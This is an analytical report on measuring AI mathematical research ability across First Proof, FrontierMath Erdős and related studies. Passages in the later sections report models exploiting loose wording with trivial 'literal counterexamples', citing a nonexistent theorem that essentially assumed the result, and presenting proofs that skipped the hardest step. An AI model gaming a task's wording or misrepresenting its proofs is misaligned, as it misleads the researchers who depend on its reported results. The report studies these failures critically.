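The two figures measure different things. OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to give the agents, and the company warns that their choices may have changed as the models improved. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research. The data support a narrower claim, that a horizon measured on one kind of task can't be assumed to hold for another.

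Models seem particularly weak at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers did not consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) similarly reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

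METR has also proposed a measure that is closer to a crossover time but uses money instead of hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. METR tried the measure on a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

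Six models then tried to improve on the volunteers' record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and the highest would pay for 22 hours of human work at the assumed rate. For any larger budget, people were better value than any of the models.

METR's estimate of human effort is very uncertain, because it is based on interviews with two contributors and a model's estimates of the effort behind each improvement. The volunteers had also made 33-fold progress before the agents began. If further gains had become harder for people too, using the average effort per gain would underestimate the work people would need to do and make the agents' horizons look too short.

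## Research problems that took experts weeks or longer

METR had to estimate how long people need for most of its longest tasks. Mathematical research includes hard problems on which experts have already had ample time, since mathematicians often spend weeks or months on a single problem. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI on problems that its contributors have solved but not published. Epoch AI has built tests from problems that nobody has solved.

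### First Proof's informal round

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions from its eleven authors' own research. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. Most were lemmas, intermediate results that the mathematicians needed for larger works. They posted the questions on 5 February 2026 and released their answers on 13 February.

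Anyone could take part with any system. The organisers set no rules on human help and did not grade the answers. OpenAI entered a model that was still in training. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented on them, and chose the best of a few attempts for some problems. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed at least five of its proofs were correct. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos claimed two solutions in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, though both were still under audit when they wrote.

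Without such help, public models solved only two of the ten problems in the organisers' preliminary tests, according to Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule*. Each system had one attempt per question. OpenAI's higher count could come from a stronger model, more attempts or the experts' comments, but the round was too informal to separate these explanations.

### The graded round of June 2026

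For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that they admitted only systems built on models publicly available by 28 May. Each system had 24 hours to return proofs for ten new problems, with no token limit and no human help. These rules excluded some strong candidates. Gulf News' *Elite maths trial shows AI still falls short of top human problem-solvers* notes that Google's mathematics system Aletheia and the full, unreleased version of Claude Mythos were absent.

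OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt, and three university teams entered harnesses. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, and UCLA's Moonshot ran mainly on the same model, while Princeton's Momus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Thirty specialists refereed the proofs. Two or three referees read each proof without knowing which system had written it, and rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. A proof passed if it needed minor revisions at most. When referees were unsure how to classify a mathematical gap, the organisers told them to call it minor only if they trusted a specialist to fix it without anyone checking the repair.

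| System | Problems passed, out of 10 | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 1 | $1,014 |
| All four pooled | 7 | $9,116 |

Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, puts ProofCouncil's score at six or seven because some grades were borderline. ProofCouncil also missed a chance at a seventh pass when errors at OpenAI's end left it with no answer to one problem, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved alone. Since ProofCouncil did at least as well as that model on the other nine, the organisers think it would plausibly have passed that problem too. Timeouts also seem to have corrupted parts of Momus's run, so its single pass may understate what it can do.

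In April, the contributors tried the ten problems on several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit, and none of the models solved any. A few weeks later, systems with a day to work solved seven between them. The longer limit probably helped, but the April tests did not include GPT-5.5 Pro, so some of the gain may come from the stronger model.

Abouzaid and colleagues planned a third round for August to October 2026. The June results predate GPT-6 Astra, so they do not measure current models.

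### What the contributors' working times measure

Before the test, the contributors described how hard their problems had been. Six of them gave a working time or an estimate of one:

| Field of the problem | Time people needed | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
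| Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student (estimate) | 0 of 4 |
| Stochastic differential equations | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |

The time experts spent on a problem poorly predicted whether the systems could solve it. The lattice problem arose from months of work by the mathematicians Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, yet ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. No system made substantial progress on the geometry problem, which had taken Larry Guth of MIT perhaps four full working days.

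Greene and McCoy had set out to prove a broader conjecture. They settled a special case in 2020, returned to it in 2023, and only then realised that they could prove a stronger result. ChatGPT was given the finished statement and told that it was true, so it would be misleading to conclude that the model did months of work for $11. A fair comparison would use the time another specialist needs from the same starting point, which nobody has measured.

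Richard Schwartz of Brown University worked on a problem about paper Möbius bands, with interruptions, for about four years, and he contributed a variant of it. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his published solution could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might need years. Three systems passed, all by adapting his published proof. Whether the task they completed would take a person days or years depends on whether that proof counts as part of the starting material.

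### Selection by human success

No mathematician took the test, although Nature reported that the models had not lived up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians, and Gulf News concluded that "the humans are still winning". Each problem was in the set because its contributors had solved it, so the human score is 100% by construction, much as it is for the people who wrote FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems.

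There is only indirect evidence of how other specialists in the same fields would have done. One referee thought that an expert who knew certain earlier papers could solve the computability problem in a few hours. On a problem about matroids, abstract structures that generalise linear independence, the referees spent a long time on a gap in ProofCouncil's argument and found ideas for closing it, but not a proof. The organisers could have obtained a human baseline by asking some of the thirty referees to attempt the problems before seeing any answers.

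In future rounds, it may also be harder to tell what people solved without AI. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April.

Open problems reverse the bias that comes from testing models on problems experts have solved. They are included only because people have failed to solve them, so the human score is automatically zero. Suppose experts take up 100 problems and solve 40 within a year, and a model solves 24 of those 40 and 6 of the other 60. The model looks inferior on the first set, where it scores 60% against the experts' 100%, and superhuman on the second, where it scores 10% against their zero.

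| Problems in the test | Experts | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 that experts solved | 100% | 60% |
| The 60 that experts did not solve | 0% | 10% |
| All 100 | 40% | 30% |

The experts are ahead overall, but that depends on how many problems they solved. Let *s* be the share that experts solve, *a* the model's success rate on those problems, and *b* its success rate on the rest. The model solves more problems than the experts if

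*b*(1 − *s*) > (1 − *a*)*s*

At the example's success rates of 60% and 10%, the model solves more problems than experts do whenever experts solve fewer than 20% of the problems they attempt. First Proof gives an estimate of *a*, and a set of open problems gives an estimate of *b*. Neither measures *s*, because mathematicians rarely publish lists of problems they gave up on.

### Epoch AI's open problems

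In January 2026 Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems that had resisted serious attempts by professional mathematicians. A solution has to be an object that a program can check, such as a graph with certain properties. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that most open problems call for a general proof and don't fit this format. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the 50 problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect solver might score only 60% to 90%.

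Adamczewski and Bloom avoided both difficulties by asking for proofs in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof used for the 2024 olympiad. Their set has 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them in August 2026 from 652 that were still open. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, and included only those whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model can succeed by proving or disproving a conjecture.

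Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours, whichever came first. The models had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the official run, but at a cost of $405. Epoch AI had metered the unreleased model at the prices of an older one, which let it overspend, and did not count that solution. In further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, Astra solved two more. Its record across all attempts, including the official run, was:

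| Erdős problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cheapest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts behind the pooled score of 5 out of 68 cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, but 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures produced no solutions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes AI breakthroughs on problems of this kind as "real but still fairly uncommon".

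The Lean requirement may have hidden some successes. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved another famous Erdős conjecture with an 18-page written proof. The later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the Lean library lacked. A model that found a similar argument during the test could easily have run out of money before finishing the formal proof.

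### What 2 out of 68 shows

In August 2026, every mathematician had a score of zero on this set. Astra's two solutions beat the best individual score, although people had had far more than 72 hours, since Erdős posed problem 1 in 1931. Taken literally, the strict definition of superhuman applies, with all mathematicians as the comparison group and several decades as the time budget.

That is a weak conclusion, however, because one solution would have been enough to reach it, and anyone who settles an old question meets the same condition. Schwartz did so when he solved the original Möbius band problem, which had been open for almost 50 years, but this did not show that he was better than every other geometer at geometry in general. Astra's 66 failures don't count against it in this comparison, since people had failed on those conjectures too.

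The solutions are still impressive because they show that a model can find, without help, answers that specialists had wanted and missed. Specialists may have simply overlooked some of these answers. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of infinite graph existed, but Astra's disproof of problem 74 shows that it does not. The argument is elementary, so mathematicians who believed the conjecture may have spent their time trying to construct the graph instead of trying to prove that it couldn't exist.

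To find out whether people or AI systems solve such problems faster, researchers would need to know the rate at which people solve them. They could take a list of comparable problems that were open in, say, 2015 and count how many of those problems were solved each year by mathematicians before AI systems were used on them. If people typically solved one in 68 per year, an AI system that solved two of 68 in a single run, with 72 hours per problem, would have a large advantage.

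### OpenAI's proofs of August and October 2026

The official score soon stopped accurately reflecting what AI could do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a results page for the benchmark, reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many of these solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month.

It is hard to calculate a success rate from such a release without knowing how many problems the model attempted. The same issue arose in August, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged failed attempts at other major problems, but the company had not disclosed how many.

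Bloom fixed his list of problems before the October release, so nobody could add successes or drop failures afterwards. Of the 68 problems, 17 (25%) have been solved. This is not a score for one model, because Epoch AI counts solutions from anyone, with or without AI. Epoch AI also does not know what outside solvers spent.

The checking is incomplete. Epoch AI links to OpenAI's Lean proofs and papers for the solved Erdős problems, but these cover at most 17 of the 700 or more results. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, according to an article on the ten results from August (SiliconANGLE, 2026). None of the ten had been peer reviewed when the article appeared.

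Understanding a proof can take much longer than verifying it. Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that Astra's five proofs in their study are correct, but say mathematicians have not properly "digested" them. They also caution that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of known ones.

### A random sample of conjectures

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 recent mathematics papers at random and took one conjecture from each, so their selection did not depend on human success or on a record of failed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the conjectures first, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried those that remained unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried whatever was left.

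The models claimed to settle 125 of the 200 conjectures, with 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. The median cost of an attempt was between $0.41 and $1.71, depending on the model. A fresh copy of the model that wrote each answer reviewed it, and 84% of the answers passed. No expert checked them, and a copy can repeat the original's mistakes.

Many of the claimed solutions would not impress the people who made the conjectures. The reviewing models classed about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two rounds as standard examples that a specialist would try early on. Some exploited loose wording, such as a "literal counterexample" that was a graph with a single point, which the conjecture was probably not meant to include. Nine of the proofs concerned conjectures that later papers had already settled.

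Differences in verification partly explain the gap between 125 out of 200 here and 2 out of 68 on Bloom's list, but the problems also differ greatly. A conjecture at the end of a new paper may be one that nobody has seriously tried to prove. Bloom similarly says that many of the problems AI solved on his website were obscure and were solved with well-known techniques. We can't infer much about human ability from the fact that a problem is open unless we know how much time people have spent on it.

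### The case that models already surpass mathematicians at some tasks

Bloom's support for this view is particularly credible because he had criticised the use of Erdős problems as a measure of AI progress. He and Adamczewski now write that AI solutions to three famous problems mark a "watershed moment" in AI's ability to do meaningful research. In their own test, unlike in company announcements, they chose the problems in advance, fixed the budget and published the failures.

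Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, had thought about the Unique Games Conjecture for more than a decade. Mint reports that when she suggested in August 2026 that AI might solve it one day, a colleague thought she was joking. Two months later, a solution appeared among OpenAI's papers. If it is correct, a model will have solved a problem that a leading specialist had not solved in years of thought.

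*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) makes a deliberately modest conjecture that some AI tools will soon accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, at some cost and with some human supervision. The proofs from First Proof and the Erdős set already satisfy a weak version of it. Much stronger versions, in which a model solves most problems a specialist brings to it, would need evidence that includes the specialist's failures as well as successes.

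### The case that experts keep an advantage in choosing, framing and judging problems

The Harvard Gazette divides mathematical research into finding a good question, developing a framework for it, and solving it. First Proof tests only the last step. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of its organisers, said in February that AI was "not so good at making a creative leap". Martin Hairer, another organiser and a Fields Medal winner, called the idea of AI replacing mathematicians "complete nonsense" for the time being. He found it hard to believe that models of the current type would suddenly produce genuinely new insights.

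Some later results count against that prediction. In June, ProofCouncil solved the problem on stochastic differential equations using a new approach and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human authors had. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

Other results from the same round support Williams and Hairer. One problem was to determine when a certain inequality about weighted coin flips holds. Its authors thought their main contribution was a link to a well-known conjecture in combinatorics, which let them use existing theorems. ProofCouncil passed with a correct and partly original answer, but it did not identify its central tool as a version of that conjecture, and it missed a better result that the referees could see was within reach.

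The systems were also unreliable at judging their own work. On Guth's geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that does not appear in the earlier paper of his it named, and the theorem was essentially the statement it had to prove. The referees often found that a proof gave routine steps in great detail but omitted the hardest one. A mathematician who receives ten such proofs has to check which are sound, and in June that took thirty specialists. Lean removes much of this work when a problem can be formalised, but it can't be used to judge whether a counterexample, such as a one-point graph, is interesting.

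Daniel Litt, a mathematician whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his own work discovering the right lemma is often much harder than proving it. The lattice problem fits his description, since Greene and McCoy needed years to see which result was within reach. But this testimony is about how people work and does not show that models are worse at finding lemmas. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure whether they are. One possibility would be to give specialists an unlabeled mixture of lemmas and conjectures proposed by people and by models, and record which ones they choose to spend the next month on.
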